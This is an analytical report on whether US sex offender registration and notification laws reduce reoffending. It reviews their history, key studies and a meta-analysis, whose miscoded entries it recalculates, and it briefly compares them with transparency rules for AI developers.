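# Why popular safety laws persist without evidence that they work, and what this means for AI safety rules

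## What registration and notification laws are and how they spread

Registration and notification laws are American laws about people convicted of sex offences. Registration requires them to give the police an address and other details after release, and to keep these up to date. Notification makes that information public, now mostly on state websites. Congress and the states adopted the laws in the 1990s to cut reoffending. Since 1995, researchers have tested whether they do so by comparing how many people commit new sex offences with and without the law. Most have found no clear reduction. In *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, the criminologists Zgoba and Mitchell (2021) pooled 18 studies covering 474,640 people and found no statistically significant effect. Over the same years, the laws have expanded to cover more offences, require people to register for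 longer and make more information public.

### Two duties, and how each should work

Registration came before notification and can exist without it. In *Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, the law professor Logan writes that registrants must provide photographs, home and work addresses, vehicle descriptions, online names, and details of scars and tattoos. They must confirm this information at least once a year for at least ten years, often for life, and a lapse is a felony. According to the California Department of Justice's *Summary of California Registration Laws*, everyone convicted of a listed sex crime in that state must register with the local police. But the state's website gives a home address for some of these people, only a city and ZIP code for others, and nothing for a group that state law excludes.

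Registration is meant to help the police prevent and solve sex crimes. Officers know which convicted people live in their area and can watch them more closely. When someone reports a sex crime, officers have a list of possible suspects with addresses. This is meant to make registered people who offend again more likely to be caught, and so deter them from trying. But the addresses may be out of date. *Disclosing Sex Offenders' Residences to Improve Public Safety*, from the Transparency Policy Project, cites an estimate by the advocacy group Parents for Megan's Law that about a quarter of sex offenders fail to comply with registration. The culprit may also not be on the list. In New York, by a count that Logan cites, 96% of arrests for sex crimes were of people with no earlier conviction for one.

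Notification relies on residents instead, and the state only releases the information. Residents have to learn that a registered person lives nearby, remember it, and act on it, by keeping their children away or telling the police about suspicious behaviour. If they do, the registered person has fewer chances to offend and a higher risk of being caught.

Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, wrote both chains down as a simple model of a possible offender's choice. Four things matter in it:

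- the chance of punishment for an offence against a particular victim
- the effort of reaching that victim
- the severity of the punishment
- how attractive crime is compared with a lawful life

Registration raises the chance of punishment, especially for offences against people who live near the registrant. Notification should do the same and make neighbours harder to target. It also adds public exposure to the punishment for a conviction, which may deter people who have not been convicted. But exposure may leave people already on the website with less money, fewer friends and less peace of mind, which can make a lawful life less attractive and push them towards reoffending. So in theory notification could reduce sex crime overall while making registered people more likely to offend again, and we need data to tell which effect is larger.

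### From a police list to a public website

In the 1930s, American cities began to require convicted felons of all kinds to register. In 1947, California set up the first statewide registry specifically for sex offenders. A few states followed, but legislators showed little further interest for four decades.

The modern laws began in Washington State after two crimes. A prisoner on work release who had a history of violent sexual offences murdered a young woman in Seattle, and a recently released sex offender assaulted and mutilated a boy in Tacoma. The prosecutor Maleng recalls in *The Community Protection Act and the Sexually Violent Predators Statute* that the governor appointed a task force in response. In 1990 the legislature unanimously passed the Community Protection Act, the first law in the country to authorise officials to tell the public about released sex offenders.

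At first, officials could release information only when it was "relevant and necessary" for public protection, and local police decided when that was. Most followed guidelines from the state's sheriffs and police chiefs, under which police shared information about low-risk offenders only with each other, could warn schools and neighbours about moderate-risk ones, and issued press releases only about those at the highest risk. The legislature then expanded the law repeatedly. According to WSIPP's *Washington State's Community Notification Law*, a 2006 history from the state's public policy institute, in 1997 legislators added people convicted of kidnapping, in 2001 they ordered county websites for high-risk offenders, in 2002 they ordered a statewide site, and in 2003 they added moderate-risk offenders to it.

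The federal laws grew out of another crime, the October 1989 kidnapping of 11-year-old Jacob Wetterling near his home in Minnesota. Lawmakers asked Jacob's mother, Patty, what they could do. According to APM Reports (2016), which produced a documentary series on the case, she passed on what investigators had told her, that a list of local people with sex crimes on their record, with their addresses, would help the police. Congress passed the Jacob Wetterling Act in 1994, and states that did not set up registries stood to lose some federal crime-fighting money. Most registrants had to stay on the list for ten years and confirm their address annually, according to the *Legislative History of Federal Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, compiled by the SMART Office, the Justice Department unit that now oversees the system. Those whom a state classed as "sexually violent predators" had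 to register for life and confirm their address every 90 days. The Act allowed states to notify the public but did not require it.

In July 1994 a convicted sex offender in New Jersey murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka, who lived nearby. Her mother argued that Megan would be alive if the family had known about him. New Jersey enacted a notification law that October, and in 1996 Congress passed the federal Megan's Law, which required states to disclose information about registered people when necessary to protect the public. By 1999 every state had both registration and notification laws. In 2003 Congress required each state to run a public website.

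The Adam Walsh Act of 2006, named after a six-year-old murdered in Florida, replaced the Wetterling standards. It widened the list of offences, sorted registrants into three tiers, and required them to report in person at intervals. The tiers depend on the offence of conviction, whereas Washington State had assessed how dangerous each person seemed. The statute opens with a list of victims, starting with Jacob Wetterling, who "remains missing" according to *34 U.S.C. § 20901*. The current text still has those words, though by October 2016 Danny Heinrich had admitted to killing him. Congress required registrants to report their online names in 2008, and in 2016 it added advance notice of foreign travel and a mark in some registrants' passports.

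### Rare crimes and falling rates

Crimes like the ones that prompted legislators to act are very rare. One Justice Department study, which APM Reports cites, estimated that there were between 60 and 170 "stereotypical" kidnappings nationwide in 1999. In these cases, a stranger holds a child overnight or for ransom, takes the child more than 50 miles, intends to keep the child, or kills the child. In most sexual violence, the victim knows the offender. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Female Victims of Sexual Violence, 1994-2010* (2013) reports that strangers committed about 22% of sexual violence against female victims, and Logan cites an estimate that 93% of child victims know the offender.

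The laws could still help despite these figures, since a neighbour is often someone the victim knows, and Megan Kanka's killer was the kind of person a notification might have flagged. In *Briefly*, a short guide to registries, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which supports registration, counts more than 5,000 arrests over attempted abductions by strangers between 2005 and 2023. Over 640 of the people arrested (13%) were registered sex offenders. That makes registered offenders worth watching, though registration had not stopped the ones arrested.

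Rising crime did not prompt the laws either. Prescott and Rockoff note that many states legislated quickly after one or two notorious crimes, and that sex offence rates were falling in the 1990s, when most of the laws passed. The Bureau of Justice Statistics measured a drop in sexual violence against women and girls aged 12 or over from 5.0 per 1,000 in 1995 to 1.8 in 2005. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) reports that confirmed child sexual abuse has fallen 70% since 1993. Researchers disagree about why, but public maps of registered offenders seem unlikely to be the main cause, because most of those cases involve caregivers and few involve strangers. With rates falling this way, almost any law from the mid-1990s will look like a success if one only compares the years before it with the years after.

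### How many people are on the registries

Zgoba and Mitchell put the number of registered people in the United States at over 935,000 in 2021. A 2024 NCMEC survey of states and territories found more than 972,000. The national website that links the state registries handles about 10 million searches a month, according to the SMART Office's *Recognizing the 20th Anniversary of the Adam Walsh Act* (July 2026).

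Canada adopted registration for police use but mostly did not adopt public notification. Its national registry dates from December 2004 and held 43,707 people in April 2023, according to the Department of Justice Canada. The United States has roughly eight times Canada's population and about 22 times as many registrants. Only police agencies can search the Canadian registry, according to the RCMP, the national police force. The RCMP has since opened a separate public list of high-risk child sex offenders, as reported in Canadian Lawyer's *Royal Canadian Mounted Police releases High Risk Child Sex Offender Database*.

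### What "without evidence" can mean

*Recidivism* means reoffending by someone with an earlier conviction. Researchers can only count the new arrests, charges or convictions that officials record, so they miss many offences. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates that about 12% of rapes and sexual assaults against women and girls in 2005 to 2010, including unreported ones, led to an arrest. Recorded recidivism can also rise when behaviour hasn't changed, since closer police attention may lead to more arrests for the same number of crimes.

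The *base rate* is how often something happens in a group over a stated period, before considering the effect of a law. The Bureau of Justice Statistics followed prisoners released in 2005 for nine years and found that police arrested 7.7% of the sex offenders for a new rape or sexual assault, against 2.3% of the other prisoners. For sex crimes, this contradicts critics' frequent claim that sex offenders reoffend no more than other offenders do. Still, more than nine in ten had no such arrest. The rate also depends heavily on the period, and the SMART Office gives a range for sexual recidivism from 5% after three years to 24% after fifteen. The remaining risk falls with each year a person goes without offending. Prescott (2025), in *How public registries obscure sexual recidivism risk*, analysed everyone on Michigan's registry who was living in the community and found that about half now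 pose no greater risk of a sex offence than adult men in general.

A result is *statistically significant* when chance alone would rarely produce a difference at least that large, by convention less than one time in twenty. Low base rates make significance hard to reach. Suppose a researcher compares 500 people released before a law with 500 released after it, and the base rate is 5%. If the law has no effect, about 25 people in each group will reoffend. If it prevents a fifth of those offences, the second group will have about 20. Chance alone produces a gap of five or more about half the time, so the researcher will probably report no significant effect even if the law works.

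For this reason, "without evidence of effectiveness" can describe three different situations. In one, nobody has tested the rule. Logan notes that Congress did not order an assessment of registration and notification until 2006, twelve years after the Wetterling Act. *Sex Offender Management Strategies*, Lobanov-Rostovsky's review for the Justice Department, found no study of the Adam Walsh standards as a whole.

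In other cases researchers have tested the rule and the results are unclear. The Library of Congress' *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act* (2022) assessed 28 publications and came to a similar conclusion. The publications were generally critical of the laws, but many had no comparison group or generalised from small, particular samples.

The third and strongest meaning is that researchers have tested the rule and shown that it does not work. A non-significant result shows this only if the data are precise enough to rule out any benefit large enough to matter. Zgoba and Mitchell conclude that the laws "demonstrate no effect on recidivism", which sounds like this third meaning, but a pooled null result supports that conclusion only if its margin of error is narrow.

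The distinction also determines when it is fair to call a rule *symbolic*, meaning that it shows concern or compliance without changing the outcome it was passed to change. An untested rule might be symbolic or might be working. The label also depends on which outcome is meant. NCMEC points out that much of the support for registries may rest on a "right to know" who lives nearby, and a public website can satisfy that demand even if it prevents no crime.

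### Why AI safety rules invite the comparison

The Transparency Policy Project's case study comes from *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book in which Fung, Graham and Weil analysed Washington's notification system as a transparency policy. Many rules for advanced AI developers rest on a similar idea. Developers must publish how they test their systems for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders are supposed to act on what they read. The worst harms these rules are meant to prevent are also frightening and rare, so legislators may pass the rules with wide support and then find it very hard to tell whether they work.

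## What individual studies found about reoffending

To find out whether registration and notification reduce reoffending, researchers need to know how many registered people would have reoffended without the laws. Ethics and law rule out a randomised trial, so researchers compare people the laws covered with similar people the laws missed because of where or when they were convicted. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether the two groups were similar. Nearly every American registry is now public, so a study of "the registry" usually measures the combined effect of giving an address to the police and giving it to everyone.

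### Telling the police and telling the public

Prescott and Rockoff tried to separate these two effects. In their model of how people decide whether to offend, registration should reduce reoffending, while notification might deter people with no conviction but push registered people towards crime. To test this, they used police reports of about 328,000 sex offences from 1991 to 2005 in the 15 states that had joined the FBI's incident-based reporting system by 1998. These reports give the date of most offences and the victim's relationship to the offender.

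They first established when each law took effect, and found that earlier researchers had often got the dates wrong. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, their start date for registration matched the dates in three earlier studies in only 12 cases. They traced Utah's first registry to May 1983, while the earlier studies had used 1984, 1987 and 1996. Wrong dates count some years without the law as years with it, and vice versa, which tends to hide any effect the law had.

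A harder problem was that police reports don't show whether the offender was registered. Prescott and Rockoff got around this by using the size of each registry. When Michigan's registration law took effect in October 1995, it covered only people convicted or released from then on, so the registry started empty. Any drop in sex crime caused by the law at that point must have come from unregistered people who wanted to avoid registration. As the registry filled, any effect on registered people should have grown with their number. Massachusetts included convictions back to 1981 and started with nearly 8,000 people. With enough differences like this, one can estimate both an effect that doesn't depend on the registry's size, which comes from people outside it, and an effect per registered person, which reflects reoffending. The method assumes that the size of the registry doesn't affect how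 people outside it behave.

In symbols, for each police area and month:

$$\text{offences} = b_0 R + b_1 N + b_2 (R \times S) + b_3 (N \times S) + \text{controls}$$

Here $R$ is 1 when a registration law is in force and 0 otherwise, $N$ is defined the same way for notification laws, and $S$ is the number of registered people per 10,000 residents. The controls cover lasting differences between police areas, the year and month, local incomes, unemployment, poverty and age mix, and the rates of other crimes. The table gives the estimates in reported sex offences per 10,000 residents per year, a rate that averaged 9.17.

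| | Effect with an empty registry | Added effect of each registered person per 10,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | +0.36 (not significant) | −0.098 |
| Notification | −1.17 | +0.082 |

Registration alone did not visibly deter people outside the registry, but each additional registered person per 10,000 residents was associated with about 1% fewer sex offences. The average registry held about 16 people per 10,000 residents. For a confidential registry of that size, the estimated total effect is 0.36 − (0.098 × 16), or about 1.2 fewer offences per 10,000 residents, a 13% reduction. This estimate is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

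Notification had the opposite pattern. With an empty registry, it was associated with 12.8% fewer offences, presumably because people without a conviction now had more to lose from getting one. The reduction shrank with each person added to the registry. Notification still prevented 0.78 offences per 10,000 residents a year when 4.7 people per 10,000 were registered, but it prevented none at the average registry size. By these figures, the benefit disappears at about 14 registered people per 10,000 residents. The United States, with more than 972,000 people registered, now has about 29.

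The Marginal Revolution blog post *Fear without Function* (2011) summarised Prescott and Rockoff's finding as notification laws increasing recidivism. That is right only in comparison with a confidential registry. The two per-person figures nearly cancel (−0.098 + 0.082 = −0.016), so registered people under both laws seem to offend about as often as they would under neither. On this reading, publishing the registry undoes most of the reduction in reoffending that a confidential registry achieves. Most later studies compare people who faced both duties with people who faced neither, so they should find almost no difference even if Prescott and Rockoff are right about everything.

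Registration mainly reduced offences against people the offender knew slightly. Offences by neighbours, acquaintances and others known to the victim fell significantly as registries grew. Offences by relatives, partners and friends fell less, and the drop was not significant. Offences by strangers did not change, so the laws did not seem to push offenders towards strangers, which some critics had feared. The result is mostly about acquaintances, who might live anywhere in town, though people often describe it as a finding about neighbours. Acquaintances committed 31% of the sex offences in these data, and neighbours only 2.4%.

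Two checks support Prescott and Rockoff's estimates. The same analysis showed almost no effect on car theft, fraud, drug offences and three other crimes that the laws should not affect, and leaving out any single state did not change the results. But when they let each state follow its own straight-line trend, the deterrent effect of notification fell by more than half and was no longer significant, and the effect of registration shrank by a third. They regard this test as too strict, because the effect of a growing registry is hard to distinguish from a trend. Still, the deterrent effect on people outside the registry is the least secure of their results.

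They also found no change in the share of reported offences that led to an arrest, although registration is supposed to work by making arrest more likely. They suggest that registered people avoid the crimes for which police would now catch them. That could be true, but then the data cannot confirm that registration makes arrest more likely.

The estimated size of the registration effect is a bigger problem. In *Sex Crime Arrest Data and Recidivism*, an expert report filed in a federal lawsuit in Michigan, Socia (2023) estimated that 90 to 95% of sex crime arrests involved people with no earlier sex crime conviction, both before and after registries existed. If reported crimes follow the same pattern, a registry that stopped every repeat offence would cut sex crime by 5 to 10%. In the estimate above, reduced reoffending cuts it by about 17% (0.098 × 16, out of 9.17). For that to hold, repeat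 offenders would need to be much better than first-time offenders at escaping arrest. But the margin of error allows a true effect of only 2 or 3%, which is plausible, so registration may well reduce reoffending, but by much less than estimated.

### People released with and without a registry

*Sex Offender Registries* (Agan, 2011), published in the same journal issue, reports more negative results from three tests. One compared rates of rape and other sexual abuse across states over time and found no decline after a state opened a registry or put it online. Another used records on sex offenders released from prison in 1994 in 15 states. Those who went to states where they had to register were no less likely to be arrested again than those who went to states where they did not.

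Many registries were still closed to the public in 1994, so that comparison comes closer than most to testing the effect of giving information only to police. If registration cut reoffending as much as Prescott and Rockoff estimated, some sign of it should have appeared. However, the records covered only the first three years after release, when few people are arrested for a new sex crime. The registries were also new, and states that adopted them early may have policed sex crimes differently from the others.

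Agan's remaining test compared, block by block, where registered people lived in Washington, D.C., with where crimes took place, to see whether a public map could help even in principle. According to the University of Chicago's press summary, *Studies question effectiveness of sex offender laws* (2011), knowing where a sex offender lives does little to help predict where sex crimes will happen. Agan concluded that registries do little for public safety "either in practice or in potential". This fits the finding that acquaintances far outnumber neighbours among offenders, which means that a parent who uses the map to avoid certain houses still faces most of the risk.

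A study of one city that looks only at the link between home address and crime scene cannot settle the question. Residents can also use the registry to recognise a registered person at a church or sports club, which a map of crime scenes would not show.

South Carolina had a purer form of broad notification, with every registered person listed on the state's website whatever their risk, and men there were followed for longer. In *Effects of South Carolina's Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policy*, Letourneau, Levenson and colleagues (2010) tracked 6,064 men convicted of sex crimes between 1990 and 2004, for an average of 8.4 years. Of these men, 490 (8%) faced new sex crime charges and 299 (5%) were convicted again. After allowing for how long each man had been free to offend, the researchers found that being registered made no difference to his risk in any of their models.

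The main weakness is that whether a man was registered depended largely on when he was convicted, and other things also changed over those years. After the registry began, and again after it went online, more defendants were able to plead guilty to charges that were not sex crimes. A repeat offender who did this would not count as having a new sex crime conviction, which should have made the law look more effective than it was. Even so, registered men did not appear to reoffend less.

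*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies* (2010), the same project's final report to the Justice Department, gives a more favourable estimate. It found that first-time arrests for sex crimes fell by 11% after the state's law began in 1995, or about three fewer cases a month. This is close to the 12.8% that Prescott and Rockoff attributed to deterrence by notification, but the timing gives some reason to doubt that explanation. First-time arrests did not fall any further in the six years after the state opened its website in 1999. Before that, residents could see an entry only by writing in and asking about a named person, though police could choose to warn neighbours. If fear of exposure deters people, a website that anyone can search should deter them more. Some of the 11% fall may also reflect the national decline in sexual violence.

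*Megan's Law 20 Years Later*, the study with the longest follow-up, compared people released from prison in New Jersey before and after the state's law, tracking them for at least ten years and an average of 15. Reoffending rates did not differ between the groups. The long follow-up catches late offences that shorter studies miss, but anything else that changed between the two sets of releases could also have affected the results. The study did find differences in how offending by the high-risk group developed over the first ten years, so the overall rates may not describe the most dangerous people well.

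### Minnesota's high-risk few

Prescott and Rockoff concluded from their estimates that states should register all or most sex offenders but tell the public about only a small number. Minnesota had been doing roughly this since 1997. Before release, a committee assigns each person a risk level, guided by a scoring tool. Police hold a public meeting and use the local media only for people at Level III, the highest. About 9% of those released between 1997 and 2002 were Level III.

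The main favourable result in the literature comes from Minnesota. In the Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Megan's Law in Minnesota* (2008), department researchers Grant Duwe and William Donnay followed 155 Level III people subject to notification and compared them with two other groups. The first group was released before the law and, judging by their files, would have been Level III. The second was made up of Level I and II people released in the same years as the 155 and matched to them on 20 characteristics such as age, criminal record and supervision.

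| | Notified, Level III | Released before the law | Matched Level I and II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of release | 1997–2002 | 1990–1996 | 1997–2002 |
| People | 155 | 125 | 155 |
| Arrested for a new sex crime | 5.2% | 58.4% | 15.5% |
| Average risk score (standardised) | 1.40 | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| Average supervision after release | 55 months | 20 months | 52 months |
| Released to intensive supervision | 81% | 2 people | 80% |
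| Completed treatment in prison, or still in it at release | 37% | 18% | 43% |

After adjusting for these and other differences, Duwe and Donnay estimated that notification cut the risk of a new sex crime arrest by 84% compared with the earlier releases, and by 68% compared with the matched group.

The 84% figure deserves little weight because Minnesota overhauled its supervision of sex offenders at about the same time as it introduced notification. People released before the law had much less supervision, almost none of it intensive, and the study followed some of them for up to 16 years. Statistical adjustment can't reliably separate the effects of the two changes.

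The comparison with the matched group is much better, since those people had nearly the same supervision as the notified group. They also had lower risk scores, so one would expect them to reoffend less, but they reoffended three times as often. However, the result is based on only 8 people arrested in the notified group and 24 in the matched group, and the way the groups were formed may have widened that gap. Of the 193 people whom the state originally placed in Level III, it sent 38 straight from prison into civil commitment, which is detention for people judged too dangerous to release. The notified group therefore lost about a fifth of its members, probably the most dangerous ones. Duwe and Donnay also removed from the matched group's pool 90 Level I and II people who went back to prison for breaking release conditions and came out as Level III. Those 90 had not committed a new crime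 before the state notified the public about them, while people who reoffended first could stay in the pool, which would raise the matched group's reoffending rate.

These problems probably don't explain all of a threefold difference, and notification might plausibly work here. People who abuse children often reach them through an adult, for example by dating a mother or babysitting for a colleague, and a public meeting about one man can warn those adults. Duwe and Donnay also argue that neighbours and supervising officers watch a person more effectively together, and that someone who believes people are watching may restrain himself.

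Washington State, which also reserves active warnings for the people it rates most dangerous, had a similar result. Duwe and Donnay describe a 2005 evaluation by Robert Barnoski of 8,359 people released there. The five-year rate of new sex crimes among those released was lower after the 1990 law, and also after the state tightened its risk levels in 1997. But Barnoski compared people released in different periods, without a matched group, and sex crime rates were also falling elsewhere at the time.

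Despite their results, Duwe and Donnay advised against extending broad notification to lower-risk people. Level II alone had more than twice as many people as Level III, and only about 5 to 7% of lower-risk people were arrested for a new sex crime within three years, so police would spend much more to prevent few crimes. They also noted that broad notification made it harder for people to find housing and work, and seemed to make them less likely to keep their registration up to date.

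### A cut-off date in North Carolina

A change in North Carolina law accidentally created the most convincing comparison group. The state's registry opened on 1 January 1996, was public from the start and kept people on it for ten years. In 2006 the legislature extended this to 30 years for everyone still on the registry on 1 December. By then, about 900 people who had registered in the first 11 months of 1996 had already dropped off. Registering in early December 1996 rather than late November therefore meant losing the chance to leave after ten years.

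Carr (2015), in *The Effect of Sex Offender Registries on Recidivism*, compared people on either side of this cutoff date, a method economists call regression discontinuity. It works here because nobody in 1996 could have known that the date would matter ten years later, so nobody could have sorted the more dangerous people onto one side. Carr checked this and found the two groups alike in criminal record, age and time already served. In one of the two samples the share of Black offenders differed, because few of them had registered in the first weeks after the date. Leaving those weeks out did not change the main results.

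About 1.5% of each group were convicted of a new sex crime within three years. Keeping people on the registry was estimated to lower that chance by 0.03 to 0.2 percentage points, depending on the calculation, and none of these estimates differed significantly from zero. The cutoff did not separate the groups perfectly. Some people before it were still registered, for instance because they had committed another offence, and some after it had died, moved away or successfully petitioned to leave. Carr estimated that the share of people registered differed between the groups by only 40 to 60 percentage points, so the estimates need to be roughly doubled. The largest then becomes 0.4 points, which would be a useful reduction on a base of 1.5% if it were real. But the whole sample had only about 30 new sex crime convictions, so the method could easily miss an effect of that size.

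The study also covers a narrower group than the others do, because everyone in it had already spent ten years on the registry. The risk of reoffending falls with each year without an offence, so if registries help at all, they should help this group least. The result is therefore strong evidence against the long registration periods that the Adam Walsh Act and many states now require, but much weaker evidence about registering people who have just left prison.

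Carr also tested the critics' prediction that public listing shuts people out of jobs and so leads to more property crime. There was no clear sign that people who stayed listed committed more thefts and other property crimes than those who came off. The only offences that seemed to change were procedural ones, such as breaking parole and having a gun after a felony conviction. These fell by 0.5 to 3 percentage points for people who stayed on the registry, though the difference was significant only in the larger sample. Carr suggests that regular contact with the police reminds people of the rules. If so, that contact reduced minor offences but not sex crimes.

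### Larger registries under the Adam Walsh Act

In 2007, a year after the Adam Walsh Act tied registration to the offence of conviction, about half of the states used some form of risk assessment, based on factors such as treatment, age and earlier offences. Only some states later adopted the federal standards, so researchers can compare them with the others.

Freeman (2025), in *The dangers of federalizing crime law*, compared states that adopted the standards with those that did not. Between 2007 and 2017, registries grew by 50% relative to population in the states that adopted them and by 22% in the others. Sex crimes did not fall as a result, even for the offences that the Act had newly made registrable or moved into a more serious category, where one would most expect deterrence. Freeman also concluded that sorting people by conviction made registries less likely to reduce sex crimes,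 and that notification did little to alert possible victims to offenders they did not know.

*Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk* (Hanson et al., 2025) offers one explanation for this. It found that about half of the registered people living in the community in Michigan posed no more risk than adult men in general. A registry that adds people based on conviction alone includes many such people, which leaves police less time for each of the dangerous ones.

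Freeman's result is uncertain because states chose whether to comply, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affect crime. The estimates also seem to depend on the data and methods. In an earlier version, a chapter of the dissertation *Three Empirical Essays on Crime*, Freeman reported that registration and notification lowered sex crime rates after a delay, and that registered people shifted from victims they knew to strangers. Prescott and Rockoff had found no such shift. The two versions are not quite comparable, since the dissertation's finding covers the laws in general and the article's covers the 2006 Act. But in both, Freeman concludes that sorting by conviction makes registries less effective.

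### Where the findings conflict

Studies of ordinary public registries, which list nearly everyone convicted, largely agree. Researchers found no detectable drop in sex crimes by the people listed in South Carolina, New Jersey or North Carolina. They did find drops in Minnesota and Washington, where officials judged how dangerous each person was and saved their strongest warnings for a few. Minnesota's result conflicts with Prescott and Rockoff's suggestion that exposure makes registered people more likely to reoffend. Both could be true if exposure increases reoffending on average while extra watchfulness outweighs that effect for a small, closely supervised group, but nobody has tested this explanation.

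Researchers agree less about registration for police use only. Prescott and Rockoff estimated that it had a benefit, but Agan did not find one among people released in 1994. By 1999 every state also had a notification law, so researchers have few new chances to test police-only registration with American data. It is plausible that information has different effects when only the police have it than when the public has it too, and this would explain why studies of registration and notification together find so little. The evidence for this idea still comes mainly from one analysis of 15 states.

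It is also unclear whether these laws deter first offences. The question deserves more attention than it gets, because people without a record commit most sex crimes. The two estimates that show a deterrent effect are of similar size, but in one the effect comes from notification, and in the other from a law that was in place before the website opened.

Years after publishing rival papers, Agan and Prescott reviewed the research together. In *Offenders and SORN Laws*, a chapter that weighs all these channels, they found "virtually no evidence" that the laws reduce recidivism or otherwise make the public safer.

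## What the combined evidence can and cannot show

Most studies of registration and notification are too small to show much on their own, so researchers combine them in a *meta-analysis*, a weighted average of their results. The best known is by Zgoba and Mitchell, which Socia cited in the Michigan lawsuit as the most comprehensive finding that the laws have no effect on reoffending. But their numbers don't support a conclusion that strong, and several of the entries used to calculate them are wrong.

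### Odds ratios and the pooled result

The meta-analysis expresses each study's result as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. In Minnesota, police arrested 8 of the 155 notified people for a new sex crime, so the odds were 8/147, or 0.054. In the matched group they arrested 24 of 155, so the odds were 24/131, or 0.183. The odds ratio is 0.054 divided by 0.183, about 0.30. A ratio below 1 means lower odds under the law, and 0.30 means 70% lower. When few people reoffend, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two reoffending rates (0.33 here).

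Each odds ratio comes with a *confidence interval*. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In practice, people read the interval as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and a result is statistically significant when that range excludes 1. The Minnesota interval, 0.13 to 0.68, is wide because it is based on only 32 arrests.

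Zgoba and Mitchell started from 1,280 publications on Google Scholar, ended with 18 usable studies, and pooled one odds ratio from each. The pooled odds ratio was 0.962, with an interval from 0.685 to 1.351. For sexual reoffending alone, the pooled odds ratio from 17 studies was 0.978, with an interval from 0.609 to 1.572.

Both averages are very close to 1, but the intervals matter more. The first interval runs from 31% lower odds of reoffending to 35% higher. If 50 of every 1,000 people would reoffend without the laws, anywhere from about 35 to about 66 could reoffend with them. Registration could therefore be well worth having or a serious mistake.

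The intervals are so wide because the 18 studies disagree. Their odds ratios range from 0.18 to 25.5, and by the authors' measure about 99% of the variation between them is more than chance would produce. There are two common ways to average such results. A *fixed-effect* average assumes that every study measures the same true effect, and gives precise studies much more weight. Calculated that way, the laws significantly reduce reoffending in general (0.865) and significantly increase sexual reoffending (1.069), which is a good reason to distrust the method here. A *random-effects* average, which Zgoba and Mitchell rightly preferred, assumes that the true effect differs from place to place. Each study's weight is then

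$$w = \frac{1}{v + \tau^2}$$

where $v$ is the study's own sampling variance and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects between studies. When $\tau^2$ is large, it swamps $v$ and all the weights come out nearly equal. A study of 180 people then counts for almost as much as one of 17,000. By a calculation made here, a plain average of the 18 odds ratios, with every study weighted equally, also gives 0.962. (One averages the logarithms, so that a halving and a doubling cancel out.)

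### Five studies that do not belong in the average

With nearly equal weights, one extreme result can move the average a long way. The most extreme is an odds ratio of 25.5 from a doctoral dissertation by Fundack (2019), *Maryland Sex Offender Registry and Sex Offender Recidivism*. Taken literally, it means that registration would raise a reoffending rate of 5% to 57%. Fundack analysed statewide crime figures and records on 1,985 people from two counties. All of these people were on the registry, so there was no unregistered group to compare them with. Zgoba and Mitchell noted that this effect was much larger than the others and kept it in the average.

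The famous result of almost exactly zero effect depends on one dissertation. Without it, the average falls to 0.79, with an interval of about 0.60 to 1.05 (again calculated here, with equal weights).

But it would be unfair to remove only the study that makes the laws look worst, because four other entries also don't compare registered people with similar unregistered people. Two of those four favour the laws.

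The first is *How Dangerous Are They?* (Cohen and Spidell, 2016), which Zgoba and Mitchell list as a study of 93,524 people with an odds ratio of 0.463. It compared 3,909 sex offenders under federal supervision with 89,615 people under supervision for other crimes, and did not test registration. Within three years, police arrested 17.5% of the sex offenders and 31.4% of the others. The arrest rates for sex crimes were 2.8% and 0.5%, an odds ratio of about 5.7. Zgoba and Mitchell list 0.550, which would mean that sex offenders were less likely than the others to be arrested for a sex crime. One gets that figure only by reading 0.5% as 5%.

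Bouffard and Askew's study has the lowest odds ratio in the set, 0.182. It used data from one large metropolitan area in Texas, according to *Jeff Bouffard published in Crime & Delinquency Journal* (Van Brocklin, 2019). The study is a time series of sex offence rates there and doesn't follow individuals.

A Florida study used statewide totals to measure the share of sex crime arrests that were of people with an earlier conviction. That share rose from 4.9% to 7.5% after registration began. The study's odds ratio of 1.964 appears to show a large increase in reoffending, but the share would also rise if the law only deterred first-time offenders.

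The last study is by Prescott and Rockoff. Its data cover 328,260 sex offences reported to police, and many of the people who committed them had never been in prison. Zgoba and Mitchell use the number of offences as the study's sample size and include it in their total of 474,640 "formerly incarcerated individuals". They also give the study a single odds ratio of 1.499, though its main finding was that registration and notification push reoffending in opposite directions.

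If one takes out the 328,260 offences and the 89,615 people whose crimes were not sexual, the total drops from 474,640 to about 57,000.

The table gives the published averages and two averages recalculated for this report with equal weights. The last row includes only studies that compare people convicted of sex offences under different registration or notification rules.

| Studies in the average | All reoffending | Sexual reoffending |
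|---|---|---|
| As published (18 and 17 studies) | 0.962 (0.685–1.351) | 0.978 (0.609–1.572) |
| Without Fundack (17 and 16) | 0.79 (0.60–1.05) | 0.79 (0.57–1.09) |
| Without all five (13 and 12) | 0.82 (0.69–0.98) | 0.81 (0.62–1.06) |

The corrected averages lean towards a modest benefit, but whether they are significant depends on how the studies are weighted. With the standard random-effects weights, the average without Fundack becomes 0.78 (0.63–0.97), which is significant, while the all-reoffending figure in the last row becomes 0.84 (0.68–1.02), which is not. Because the choice of weights can so easily change whether a result is significant, conclusions should depend little on whether it is.

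### Raw comparisons and falling crime

The odds of reoffending were about 20% lower, but many of the comparisons behind that figure weren't fair. Zgoba and Mitchell used raw reoffending rates, without adjusting for differences between the groups, because researchers adjust for different things and the adjusted results are hard to combine. But they also left out several studies that reported only adjusted results, and they excluded none for having a weak design.

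Raw rates can mislead in either direction. In one study, the odds ratio for sexual reoffending was 1.72 for people under extensive notification compared with those under limited notification. But officials usually warn the public most about the people they consider most dangerous, who would probably reoffend more even if the warnings helped. The meta-analysis lists South Carolina as having a significant 15% increase in the odds of a new sex crime charge, but the original study found no difference after adjusting for how long each man had been free.

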